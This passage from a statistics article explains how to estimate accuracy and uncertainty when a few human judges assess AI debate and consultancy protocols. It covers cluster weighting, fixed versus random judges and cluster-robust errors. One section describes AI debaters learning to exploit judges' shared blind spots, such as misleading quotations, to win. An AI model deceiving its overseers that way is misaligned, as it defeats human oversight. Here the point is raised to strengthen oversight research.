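An analyst can estimate judge-averaged accuracy by averaging the judges' accuracies or, equivalently, weighting each judgment by 1/n_j. *Adjusting for informative cluster size in pseudo-value based regression approaches* (2022) uses these weights for clusters of patients and notes that weighted and unweighted analyses lead to different conclusions only if cluster size is informative. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* describes the target as the population of typical members, meaning one member picked at random from each cluster, rather than the population of all members.

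Equal weighting removes the bias that comes from busy judges, but it can increase the variance, because a judge with two judgments counts as much as a judge with 1,000. The variance of the equally weighted average is

σ_b²/J + (1/J²) × Σ(w/n_j)

where w is the average variance within judges, 0.1533 in the example. The second term is small as long as everybody gives a fair number of judgments. In the concentrated example the standard error is 2.6 points, well below the 4.0 of the pooled figure, so equal weighting reduces both bias and variance. Pooling does badly here because it bets two thirds of the result on two people.

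Weighting judges equally has a drawback when some of them contribute very few judgments. If the ten other judges had given only two judgments each, those 20 judgments would carry ten twelfths of the weight in the average.

| Weighting | Standard error, ten judges give 100 each | Standard error, ten judges give 2 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every judgment equally | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Every judge equally | 2.6 | 7.7 |
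| Minimum variance | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Minimum-variance weights are a compromise between weighting judges equally and weighting them by their number of judgments. Each judge's accuracy gets a weight of n_j/[1 + (n_j − 1)ρ], which is the judge's effective sample size. This can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 24, so a judge with 1,000 judgments gets only 1.2 times the weight of one with 100. Trial designers use similar weights. Kerry and Bland found that these required a smaller sample than either equal weights or weights by cluster size, according to *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials*.

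This compromise is safe only when workload is uninformative. With ten judges giving two judgments each, pooled accuracy would be about 91% and judge-averaged accuracy 80%, and the minimum-variance estimate would be about 87%, which is neither average. Mixed-effects models weight clusters in a similar way. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* both warn that these models can be biased when cluster size is informative, and the second paper finds them biased for both averages. It also reports notable gains in precision from these models when size is uninformative.

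A team that hasn't yet collected its data can avoid the dilemma by giving every judge the same workload. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, the researchers assigned every experiment to every judge. If all the judges finish, pooled and judge-averaged accuracy are the same. Chance could still give a judge more consultants arguing for the wrong answer than for the right one, so the researchers computed consultancy accuracy separately for the two cases and averaged the results with equal weight.

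### Leaving out one judge at a time

An analyst can see how far a result depends on individual judges by recomputing it without each one in turn. In the concentrated example, removing the largest contributor of the twelve judges lowers pooled accuracy from 86.6% to 83.9%, which is below the naive 95% interval of 85.4% to 87.8%. Removing the two largest contributors lowers it to 77.8%. Removing any one of the ten light contributors changes the original 86.6% by at most 0.7 points.

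Removing the best judge always lowers the average, so the fall alone proves little. The analyst has to compare its size with the change in a balanced panel. With 250 judgments from each judge, removing the best lowers accuracy from 80% to 78.9%, and removing the worst raises it to 81.3%. For the same reason, the analyst should report the results of removing each judge in turn, or at least their full range, and avoid choosing which judge to remove after seeing the scores.

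A narrow range can also mislead. If the two busy judges had been the ones at 82% and 80%, pooled accuracy would have been 80.6%, and removing either of them would have changed it by less than a point. But the effective number of judges would still be 4.3, and on another panel the large workloads might have gone to judges at 68% and 66%. The effective number reflects how much the result depends on which judges happen to be busy, which leaving judges out can miss because it only measures how much the busy judges differ from the others on this panel.

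*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, suggests reporting both measures of each cluster's influence and summaries such as the effective number of clusters. It also warns that standard significance tests for clustered data tend to be unreliable when a few clusters are unusually large. Readers can calculate these figures themselves if a paper lists each judge's number of judgments and accuracy, which takes twelve rows in the running example. Medical researchers seldom publish even the counts. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, a review, found that only three trials, or 4%, reported the size of each cluster, although about half used methods that assume cluster size is uninformative.

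## Whether the claim is about these judges or about judges in general

The naive standard error of 0.73 points is about right for a claim about these twelve judges alone, but too small for a claim about people in general. If the team says only that its own judges pick the correct answer in 80% of debates of this kind, it doesn't matter how other people would have done. The only uncertainty is then which questions each judge happens to get right. This is the variance within judges, so the standard error is √(0.1533/3,000), or 0.71 points.

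Statisticians call judges fixed when a claim concerns only these people, and random when they stand for a wider population of possible judges. The word describes the part that the judges play in the claim, so the same twelve people can be fixed in one sentence of a paper and random in the next. The case for the larger standard error of 2.5 points is therefore an argument, and someone could reject any of its premises:

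1. The claim is about a population of judges that is wider than the team's recruits.
2. The recruits are a sample of that population.
3. Judges in the population differ in accuracy.
4. Another sample would therefore have produced a different average, so the standard error should include the variance between judges.

### The same argument about words, faces and therapists

Psychologists have argued about this for decades, mostly about the words used in experiments. The best-known text is Herbert Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Researchers would test many participants on a short list of words, compute the error from the variation between participants, and draw a conclusion about the language. Clark objected that words differ from one another, as people do. An analysis that treats the words as fixed supports a conclusion only about the words on the list, because another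 list might give a different result.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) extended the criticism to experiments that use photographs of a few people to represent a whole ethnic group. Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), gives an example closer to oversight studies, in which a clinical psychologist compares a new therapy for depression with the standard one, using patients who see different therapists. If the analysis ignores the therapists, one or two gifted ones can make the new therapy look better than it is. The therapists correspond to judges and the patients to judgments.

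In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with words and found that in extreme cases the usual tests raised false alarms at least ten times as often as they should.

### Whether the claim reaches beyond the recruits

A team could reply that it claimed nothing about people other than its judges, and some claims are that narrow. For example, one non-expert who can reliably supervise an expert through debate is enough to show that it is possible, so the variation between people doesn't matter.

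Most papers are meant to support a claim about more than the judges they studied. One way to check whether a particular paper is meant to do so is to ask what the team would count as a replication. Suppose another laboratory repeats the study with twelve new judges and gets 70%. If the team thinks the two results conflict, it has been treating its judges as random, because a claim about only the original twelve can't conflict with a finding about twelve other people. Judd and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of ordinary psychology experiments as finding out whether an effect would show up again with other samples of participants.

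### Whether the recruits are a sample of anyone

Studies recruit judges who answer an advertisement, pass a test and have time to take part, so the judges are not a random sample of people. Treating them as fixed for this reason, as some researchers do, makes the problem worse if the claim is still about judges in general. A fixed-judge interval around a general claim assumes that unseen judges would average exactly the same as the ones in the study. That assumption is much stronger than random sampling, and it is very implausible when the observed judges range from 66 to 92%.

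A better reply is to name a population that the recruits could plausibly be a random sample of, such as the people whom the same advertisement, test and pay would have attracted. This population is real enough, since the team could recruit twelve more judges from it, but it is much narrower than "humans". The 80 ± 4.8% applies to this population, and extending the result to anyone else requires a separate argument that they resemble the recruits in the ways that matter.

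Such an argument can fail for a whole literature at once. Social psychologists spent years studying the "risky shift", the finding that groups choose riskier options than individuals do. Almost all of their experiments tested new participants on the same set of choice problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative, according to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*. Similarly, if several debate papers shared one pool of trained judges, their agreement would be weak evidence about judges in general.

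### Whether judges differ

The data from the invented panel clearly support the premise that judges differ in accuracy. The mean square between judges was about 12 times the mean square within judges, and this ratio would be near 1 if the judges were equally accurate.

Making the correction routinely may have a drawback in studies where the judges are equally good. Forster and Dickinson found that tests allowing for variation in both people and words become very conservative when one of those sources of variation is small, so they miss real effects. For a single accuracy figure the drawback is modest, because the estimated variance between equally good judges will usually be small.

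### When clustering makes the error too large

The most serious challenge comes from economists, who accept that members of a cluster resemble each other but deny that this is a reason to adjust standard errors. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to cluster depends on how the data were produced. One reason to cluster is that the researchers sampled only some clusters from a larger population. Another is that they assigned treatments to whole clusters, or at least unevenly across clusters. If neither applies, the analyst shouldn't cluster, even if doing so would change the standard error a great deal.

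They demonstrate this with a simulated population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. A coin flip decides whether each unit gets the treatment, which raises the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. The simulation then draws 1% of the units at random, estimates the effect, and repeats this 10,000 times. Ignoring the clusters gave a standard error of 0.007 and intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time, as they should. Clustering gave a standard error of 0.051, about seven times as large, and intervals that contained the true value every time.

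The clustered standard error is too large here because every sample includes all 100 clusters. The mix of helped and harmed clusters is always the same, so differences between clusters don't make the estimate vary from sample to sample. If the 100 clusters had been drawn at random from 1,000, some samples would have contained more helped clusters than others, and the clustered standard error would have been right. Abadie and colleagues describe the clustered and unclustered standard errors as "correct, but for different estimands", where an estimand is the quantity a study sets out to estimate. The sample looks the same in both cases, so researchers cannot tell from the data which standard error to use.

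Differences between judges do not by themselves require clustering by judge. A company with 500 judges might log every verdict and audit 3,000 chosen at random from the whole log. To estimate what share of its verdicts is correct, it would not need to cluster, however much the judges differ. The twelve-judge study is different because the team first selected people and then collected 250 verdicts from each.

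Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in a later version of the same paper, apply the idea to census data on 2,632,838 Americans. They estimate the relation between earnings and having attended college. The standard error is 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. But the data include all the states, and each state has people with and without college, so the clustered figure is far too large. Their own correction gives 0.0035. It uses a weighted average of two variances:

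true variance = q × (variance if the study includes every cluster) + (1 − q) × (clustered variance)

Here q is the share of the population's clusters that appear in the study. The formula concerns treatment effects, so it applies to comparisons in which each judge works under both protocols. The clustered standard error is then too large if the study includes a large share of the judges it makes a claim about and the protocols' relative merits differ from judge to judge. With twelve judges out of the thousands of people who might have answered the advertisement, q is close to zero, and the formula gives the ordinary clustered variance.

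Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment for a single protocol's accuracy, multiplying the between-judge part of the variance by 1 − q. The following table applies it to the running example for different population sizes, assuming the team drew its twelve judges at random from the population.

| Judges in the population | Share in the study | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 100% | 0.7 |
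| 16 | 75% | 1.4 |
| 24 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 120 | 10% | 2.4 |
| Thousands | near 0% | 2.5 |

So fixed and random are the two ends of a scale. An organisation with 24 certified overseers that tests half of them should use 1.8. But in most published studies the population is large or has no clear limit, so the economists' argument supports the larger standard error. Their derivations also assume many clusters, so a team with twelve judges should treat any such reduction as approximate.

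### Fixed and random readers in radiology

In radiology, choosing between the two kinds of claim is routine. To compare two kinds of scan, several readers, usually radiologists, interpret both scans for each patient. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* says that the US Food and Drug Administration requires this design before a product goes on the market, and that the readers should be typical of those who would use the test in practice.

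*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) lists three analyses of such data. If readers and patients are both random, the conclusion extends to similar readers and similar patients. If readers are fixed and patients are random, it extends to new patients, but only when these same readers interpret their scans. If readers are random and patients are fixed, it extends to new readers looking at these same scans. The naive interval for the twelve judges belongs with the fixed-reader analysis, because it allows for new questions but not new judges.

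The choice affects how much data a study needs. Hillis and Schartz use a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of magnetic resonance image from 114 patients. The average areas under the ROC curve were 0.941 and 0.897. This area is the chance that a reader rates a random patient with the condition as more suspicious than a random patient without it. With readers and patients both treated as random samples, the 95% interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088, and the p-value was 0.052. Hillis and Schartz then calculated how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. It would need 170 patients with six readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Treating the readers as fixed considerably reduced the number of patients needed.

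Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for a claim about readers in general, and a fixed-reader analysis when a team can't get that many. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* cites this minimum to justify its 17 readers. Seventeen is enough to estimate a variance, but nine of the readers were residents, who are still in training, so an average over all 17 describes a population in which more than half of the radiologists are trainees.

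*Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* reports both a fixed-reader and a random-reader analysis. Five observers, four experienced chest radiologists and a resident, rated the quality of images produced by different software. The researchers chose the fixed-reader analysis because they had so few observers, then repeated it with random readers, which widened the intervals. Most of the differences remained significant, but on full-dose scans the advantage of one deep-learning method over the conventional one was no longer significant for two of the image-quality questions.

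Treating readers as fixed because there are few of them is reasonable only if the claim is limited to those readers. Five readers are too few to say much about radiologists in general, whichever analysis is used. Treating them as fixed produces a narrow interval that applies only to those five, but someone skimming the paper will probably take it to apply to all radiologists. Hillis and Schartz ask researchers to state which population their conclusions cover and why, and complain that papers too often leave this out.

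Oversight researchers could report both intervals with almost no extra work, since both come from the same data. In the running example, the team would write that accuracy was 80%, give or take 1.4 points for these twelve judges on new questions and at least 4.8 points for other judges recruited in the same way.

### Hard cases

If a laboratory plans to use exactly these twelve people to oversee its models, its judges are fixed, and 80 ± 1.4% is the right interval as long as the questions stay similar and the judges neither improve nor tire. Suppose three of the twelve then leave for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, and the laboratory recruits three replacements in the same way. The standard error for the new team's accuracy is about 1.8 points, which is closer to the 2.5 points for random judges than to the 0.7 for fixed ones, even though only a quarter of the panel has changed. A laboratory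 that expects to hire should use the random-judge interval from the start.

Filtering the pool makes the judges more alike. If the team had dropped its four weakest judges before the study, the other eight would have averaged 85% with a standard error of 1.7 points. The interval would be narrower than the one for all twelve judges, despite being based on fewer people. It would be fair for people who would pass the same filter, provided that the team left the screening judgments out of the estimate, but we could learn little from it about people who would fail.

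Filtering judges by agreement needs more care than filtering them by accuracy, because it removes people who differ from the majority, including anyone who is right when the majority is wrong. This did little harm in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but the researchers could check that only because they knew the correct answers. Where nobody knows the answers, the remaining judges may agree because they share a mistake, and the small variance between them will make the result look more precise.

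When the judges are the authors, it is hard to name a population they represent, because they designed the protocol, know its weak points and want it to work. A random-judge interval would describe something like "researchers who might have written this paper", a population of little interest. It seems more honest to treat the judges as fixed and present the result as a demonstration that motivated experts can use the protocol. If only some of the judges are authors, as in the study by Michael and colleagues, the paper can report each group's accuracy, though with so few people the comparison will detect only a large difference.

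A convenience sample from one online platform is a single cluster, even though the judges are strangers to the team and there may be many of them. The platform's users share a pay scale, a typical level of education and perhaps habits from other tasks on the site. Two hundred judges from one platform can show how its users differ from each other, but not how they differ from other people. Hurlbert's example has the same problem when all the bags of leaves are placed at one spot in the lake. Adding a second platform would reveal a large difference between the two if there is one, but two platforms are far too few to estimate the variance between platforms. Until someone has tried several, the paper should name the platform in its claim.

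### Errors that all judges share

Every correction for clustering learns about uncertainty from the differences between judges. Write the accuracy of judge j as

p_j = μ + b + a_j

where μ is the average accuracy in the population that the claim is about, b is a shift common to everyone in the study, and a_j is what is peculiar to judge j. The average over many judges approaches μ + b. The variance between judges depends only on a_j, because b cancels whenever the analyst subtracts one judge's accuracy from another's. If b is −10 points because everybody in the pool trusts confident debaters too much, the estimate is 10 points too low for the wider population and the interval is exactly as wide as it would have been without the bias. Recruiting more judges from the same pool makes the interval tighter around the wrong value.

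If the whole population shares the weakness, b is zero and the study's accuracy figure is correct for the questions it used, since the researchers score verdicts against known answers. But the figure may not hold for other debates. Suppose all twelve judges fall for a certain kind of misleading quotation, which debaters use in 5% of the study's debates. The judges get all of those wrong and about 84% of the rest right, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Now suppose that AI debaters trained to win learn to use such quotations in half of all debates. Accuracy falls to about 42%. The judges' individual accuracies would then run from about 35 to 48%, closer together than the 66 to 92% in the study, so a new interval would be narrower even though most verdicts would be wrong.

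Geoffrey Irving, writing for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), discusses this weakness in the theory of debate, which treats the human judge as an oracle that the protocol can consult on small questions. The protocol can overcome random errors by consulting the oracle often enough, but if the errors are systematic, asking again produces the same wrong answer, and the protocol has to find different questions that avoid the mistake.

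Irving considers the weaker requirement that humans are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. In the proposed protocol, one debater, Alice, defends a statement and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may pick up to a fraction ε of the possible questions and change the human's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters are ideally capable, Alice wins only when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

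The value of ε depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer the discussion so that most of what they ask falls within that 1%. Irving therefore separates the natural distribution of questions from the one that debate produces, and notes that a low error rate on the natural one doesn't make a protocol safe. Similarly, an accuracy figure from a debate study describes only the questions and debaters in that study, and a design effect computed from the judges can't be used to predict accuracy on other questions or with better debaters.

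A reader of the post asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help researchers estimate ε if they knew the right distribution of questions. The twelve-judge study has no data of this kind. To get it, the study's researchers would have to let debaters search for arguments that fool people, collect the resulting questions, and compare the judges' verdicts with answers from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes.

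## Comparing two protocols with the same judges or different ones

A weakness that every judge shares distorts the accuracy of a single protocol, but it cancels out in a comparison of two protocols if it lowers both accuracies equally. A judge's own skill can also cancel out if the judge works under both protocols. Most oversight papers compare protocols, such as debate and consultancy, so the harm from ignoring clustering depends largely on how the team assigned judges to protocols.

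Suppose the team in the running example splits its 3,000 judgments into 1,500 debates and 1,500 consultancies, and accuracy is around 80% under both. If all the judgments were independent, the variances of the two accuracies would add, and the naive standard error of the difference would be √(0.16/1,500 + 0.16/1,500), or 1.5 percentage points. A 5-point gap would then be more than three standard errors from zero, which would look like strong evidence.

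### Different judges for each protocol

Let six of the twelve judges see only debates and the other six only consultancies, with 250 sessions each. Each protocol's accuracy now depends partly on which six people worked under it. The two groups share nobody, so their variances add:

variance of the difference = 2 × (σ_b²/6 + w/1,500)

With σ_b² (between judges) at 0.0067 and w (within judges) at 0.1533, as before, the standard error is about 4.9 points, and differences in skill between judges account for more than 90% of the variance. The 5-point gap is now about one standard error from zero. The design effect is 11.5, the same as for a single accuracy, so a naive 5% test would again give a false positive about 56% of the time when the protocols are equally good.

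Assigning the judges at random stops the team from favouring one protocol, but one group can still end up stronger by luck. If the two protocols were equally good and the twelve judges kept their accuracies, the groups would differ by at least 5 percentage points in roughly three in ten random splits. The most uneven split would give one protocol 87% and the other 73%.

### The same judges under both protocols

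Now let all twelve judges see 125 debates and 125 consultancies each. Write d_j for judge j's accuracy under debate minus the same judge's accuracy under consultancy. General skill raises both accuracies, so it cancels in d_j. What remains is the effect of the protocol on that judge. Write τ² for the variance of this effect across judges. The estimated difference is the average of the twelve observed differences, and

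variance of the difference = τ²/12 + 2w/1,500

If debate helps every judge by the same amount, τ is zero and the standard error is 1.4 points, slightly less than the naive 1.5. The naive formula overstates the error here because it uses the full variance of 0.16, which includes differences in skill between judges that the comparison removes. If the effect varies between judges with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is 1.8.

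The naive standard error is exactly right when τ² equals 2σ_b²/k, where k is the number of judgments per judge under each protocol. With k = 125, this threshold is a τ of about 1 point. The threshold falls as k grows, so when each judge makes many judgments, even a small variation in the effect makes the naive standard error too small.

Using the same judges for both protocols greatly reduces the number of judges needed. If τ is 4 points, a team that split its judges between the protocols would need about 87 people, still judging 250 sessions each, to match the precision of twelve people working under both.

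*When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026), a paper on robust standard errors, shows both situations in one simulated dataset, which makes it a useful check on the algebra. The data have 40 clusters of ten observations, with a very high intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.77. The true variance is 7.94 times the naive one for a variable that differs only between clusters, and 0.23 times the naive one, or 1 − ρ, for a variable that differs only within clusters.

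Medical researchers get the same advantage from crossover trials, in which each hospital uses one treatment for a period and then switches to the other. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, give the design effect for the difference as

1 + (k − 1)ρ − kη

where k is the number of patients per hospital in each period, ρ is the correlation between two patients in the same hospital and period, and η is the correlation between two patients in the same hospital but different periods. For judges, η is the correlation between a debate judgment and a consultancy judgment by the same person. When η equals ρ, the formula reduces to 1 − ρ. When η is zero, being good at debates says nothing about being good at consultancies, and the team might as well have used different people.

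Small gaps between ρ and η can greatly change how many clusters a study needs. In the running example, a τ of 4 points corresponds to a ρ of 0.042 and an η of 0.037. Arnup and colleagues planned a trial to detect a 10% reduction in the length of stay in intensive care, using a ρ of 0.038 and an η of 0.032 from Australian and New Zealand records. A two-year crossover trial would need 27 intensive care units, compared with 196 for a one-year trial in which each unit used only one treatment. If η had been 0.010, the crossover trial would have needed 77 units. They cite a review of such crossover trials in which 34% of the sample size calculations assumed independent observations, an assumption that is nearly harmless only if ρ and η are equal or both zero.

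### How much a protocol's effect varies between judges

An analyst can get the right standard error without estimating τ by computing each judge's difference, taking the standard deviation of the twelve differences and dividing by √12. With a τ of 4 points, the observed differences would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, so the standard error would be 6.4/√12, or about 1.8 points. That figure includes both the variation in the effect across judges and the chance variation in each judge's score.

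Estimating τ itself is much harder. Even if debate helped every judge equally, chance would give the twelve differences a standard deviation of about 5.0 points. A test for extra variation at the 5% level would detect a true τ of 4 points little more than a third of the time. A team that finds no significant variation in the effect therefore has little reason to go back to the naive standard error.

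Only one of the debate studies discussed so far provides an estimate, and it suggests that τ could be large. In that study, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed logit model that gave each judge a general skill and a separate adjustment for each kind of session, with human debate as the reference. The variance of general skill was 0.2 on the logit scale. The variance of the adjustment was 0.3 for human consultancy, 0.6 for debates between AI systems and 2.8 for AI consultancy. At 80% accuracy, a variance of 0.3 corresponds to a τ of about 9 points, which would raise the standard error in the running example to about 3.0. These estimates are very rough, because the study had only 96 human consultancies and 76 AI consultancies, but they do not support the assumption that judges differ only in general skill.

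For the same reason, adding a separate constant for each judge to a regression doesn't remove clustering. *Cluster-Robust Inference* shows that these constants remove all dependence within a cluster only if the cluster influences each of its observations equally. Its example is a classroom where a good teacher helps some pupils more than others. A judge who is unusually good at debates but ordinary at consultancies creates the same problem, so the standard error still has to allow for clustering by judge.

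### Judges who serve mostly under one protocol

Many studies fall between the two designs because judges join late, leave early or take more sessions of one kind. A general formula known as the Moulton factor, which *Cluster-Robust Inference* also covers, handles these cases if the protocol's effect is the same for everyone:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ_xρ

Here m is the total number of judgments per judge, and ρ_x is the intraclass correlation of the protocol, meaning how well the protocol of one session predicts that of another session by the same judge. If each judge has only one protocol, ρ_x is 1 and the formula gives the usual 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If a coin flip decides the protocol of every session, ρ_x is zero and skill has no effect on the variance. *Bootstrap Inference with a Randomly Assigned Regressor* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion for this kind of assignment, that shared variation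 in the treatment's effect is a reason to cluster but correlated outcomes alone are not.

An exact split makes ρ_x slightly negative, because if one of a judge's sessions is a debate, each of the others is slightly less likely to be one. *Intra-Class Correlation Coefficient Ignorable Clustered Randomized Trials for Detecting Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) gives ρ_x as −1/(m − 1) when every cluster has the same fixed proportion, and substituting this into the formula gives 1 − ρ.

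Suppose six of twelve judges each see 200 debates and 50 consultancies, and the other six each see 50 debates and 200 consultancies. Then ρ_x is about 0.36 and the design effect is 4.7, so the difference between the pooled accuracies has a standard error of 3.2 points. The analyst can instead compute the difference for each judge and average the twelve differences, which cancels out each judge's skill and lowers the standard error to 1.8 points.

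| Design and analysis | Standard error if the effect is constant (points) | If it varies with a standard deviation of 4 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive formula | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Six judges per protocol | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 200/50 split, pooled accuracies | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 200/50 split, average of judges' own differences | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 125/125 split | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Uneven participation can also bias the comparison. Say all twelve judges work equally on debates, but the four best leave before the consultancies begin. If the protocols are equally good, debate scores 80% and consultancy, judged by the remaining eight, scores 75.5%. More judgments from the same people wouldn't shrink this 4.5-point gap. Comparing only the eight who did both would remove it, but would discard a third of the debates. A mixed model keeps all the data and adjusts for each judge's skill, but there are no data on how the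 four who left would have done at consultancy. If they left because they expected to be bad at it, the estimate applies only to people like those who stayed.

### Order and practice

Even when every judge works under both protocols, the order in which they use them can distort the result. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023 but developed their consultancy baseline only in June and added AI debaters in July. The pool of participants changed over those months. Those who stayed had already judged many human debates when regular feedback sessions began, and were still getting used to consultancy. Their inexperience with consultancy could have made it look worse than it is, while their months of practice at spotting bad arguments could have made it look better. The study's mixed model adjusts for who judged which sessions but has no term for time.

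Randomising the order helps but doesn't remove every problem. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) study designs in which each person receives two treatments in random order. The first treatment may change how people respond to the second, an effect called carryover. The average over both periods equals the true effect plus half the difference in average carryover between the two orders. Carryover therefore doesn't bias this average if it is the same on average in both orders.

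There's no obvious reason why practice with one protocol should help judges with the other equally in both directions. Suppose practice at debate adds 6 points to later accuracy in consultancy, because judges have learned to ask what an opponent would say, while practice at consultancy adds only 2 points to later accuracy in debate. The study would then understate the advantage of debate by 2 points if the order were random, and by 6 if every judge did the debates first.

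Testing for carryover and ignoring it if the test finds none is a poor safeguard. Liu and Zhang took data from 453 survey respondents who had answered the same question in two wordings, and subtracted 0.20 points on a three-point scale from one group's second answers. The test failed to detect this artificial carryover. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a test has less power than a test of the treatment effect that uses only the first period. They recommend using knowledge of the subject to argue that carryover is equal, and reporting how large a difference in carryover would overturn the conclusion. An oversight team could do this and also publish the comparison from each judge's first block of sessions. Carryover can't affect that comparison, but it loses the advantage of using the same judges.

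Radiologists have ways to limit these problems. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, each of 16 readers examined 30 prostate scans in two sessions, four weeks apart. In the first session, they read half of the scans with the AI software and half without it, and in the second they swapped the halves. Because each session included both conditions, a general improvement between sessions couldn't favour either. Debate researchers can't reuse a story with the same judge, but they can mix debates and consultancies within each week and randomly assign questions to protocols.

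Using different judges for each protocol avoids carryover. Hillis and Schartz note that having every reader use every test is the most efficient design for a given number of readers and cases, but that separate groups are natural when readers have training in only one test. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical papers, recommends reporting the number and order of periods, the number of clusters that followed each order and any consideration of carryover. If a debate paper gave the same details, along with the number of judgments each judge made under each protocol, its readers could identify the design.

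### A study of AI assistance for court reviewers

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) used separate groups to test whether an AI assistant helps people check court cases. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and sent the two groups to separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 debt-collection cases, spending up to ten minutes on each, and decided whether it met seven legal requirements. The assistant recommended an answer and cited passages from the case files.

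The paper reports 204 evaluations per condition, each being one student's review of one case. At 12 cases per student, 204 evaluations would come from 17 students, but splitting the 66 students evenly between two conditions would give 33 students and 396 evaluations in each. The paper doesn't explain the gap or report the number of students per condition. An earlier version, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reports 217 evaluations per condition, which isn't a multiple of 12, so at least one student's cases weren't all counted.

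Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate on the average requirement (p = 0.0001) and 25.9% faster (p < 10⁻⁹). The tests pair evaluations of the same case from the two conditions. This removes differences in difficulty between cases, but a strong student in one room still raises that room's average in up to 12 pairs. The paper describes no adjustment for this.

The p-value for accuracy implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, which allows a rough calculation of how much the omission could matter. With 17 students per condition, the result would stop being significant at the 5% level if evaluations by the same student had a correlation above about 0.25, after allowing for differences between cases. With 33 students, the threshold would be about 0.57. A correlation of 0.25 would be very high for single right-or-wrong verdicts, but each evaluation here averages seven decisions,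 which removes much of the random variation. If the seven decisions were independent and each had a ρ of 0.042, their averages would have a correlation of 0.23. Decisions about one case are probably not independent, which would lower that figure. The gain in accuracy is therefore likely to be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a p-value of 0.0001 suggests. The gain in speed is much safer, since even with 17 students per condition it would stay significant unless the correlation were nearly 0.9.

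If every student had reviewed six cases with the assistant and six without, differences in skill would have cancelled out. But students might have learned from the assistant's citations where to look in the files, which could have improved their later unaided reviews, so using separate groups was a reasonable choice. The researchers could still account for clustering without new data by computing each student's average accuracy and comparing these averages between the two groups.

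## Cluster-robust standard errors with a dozen judges

The simplest way to allow for clustering is to average each judge's verdicts and compare the averages. Economists mostly use a more general tool, the cluster-robust standard error, which also works in regressions with several protocols or other variables to adjust for. It allows any correlation among judgments by the same judge and assumes independence only between judges. It works well with hundreds of judges who contribute about equally, but with twelve the standard error is too small. How easily an analyst can correct it depends on how evenly the judges shared the work.

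### Adding up each judge's residuals

A residual is the score of a judgment, 1 or 0, minus the estimated accuracy. At an accuracy of 80%, every correct judgment has a residual of 0.2 and every wrong one a residual of −0.8. To get the variance of the estimated accuracy, the analyst adds the residuals within each judge, squares each judge's sum, adds the squares over judges and divides by the square of the number of judgments:

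variance = Σ_j (sum of judge j's residuals)² / n²

In the running example, the best judge has 230 correct judgments and 20 wrong ones, so that judge's sum is 46 − 16 = 30. The weakest has a sum of −35, and the judge at exactly 80% has a sum of zero. The squares of the twelve sums add up to 5,050. Dividing by 3,000² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with the naive 0.73.

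If the judgments were independent, each judge's residuals would mostly cancel, leaving a sum typically about 6 above or below zero. Nine of the twelve sums are further from zero than that. When the squared sums are multiplied out, the squares of the individual residuals add up to 480, which on its own gives the naive standard error. The other 4,570 is the source of the extra variance and comes from products of residuals from different judgments by the same judge.

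Unlike the design effect formula, the calculation doesn't need an estimate of the intraclass correlation ρ or assume that every pair of judgments by one judge is equally correlated. If judges tire during a long day, for example, judgments from the same afternoon will resemble each other more than judgments from different weeks. The sums include this dependence, so we don't have to model it.

*Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) traces the usual version of the estimator to Liang and Zeger (1986) and Arellano (1987). Statisticians also call it a sandwich estimator because, in a regression, the squared sums are between two copies of the same matrix. For a single accuracy, each copy is 1/n.

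### Why twelve judges are too few

The cluster-robust variance estimator is guaranteed to approach the true variance as the number of judges grows. More judgments from the same judges don't bring it closer, because the estimator combines each judge's judgments into a single sum, which reduces the 3,000 judgments to a sample of twelve sums.

One consequence is that the variance estimate is biased downward. The residuals measure each judge's distance from the panel's average instead of the population's, and the judges as a group are always closer to their own average. With equal workloads, the squared sums come out at about 11/12 of their proper size, so multiplying the variance by J/(J − 1), here 12/11, removes the bias. This raises the standard error from 2.4 to 2.5 points.

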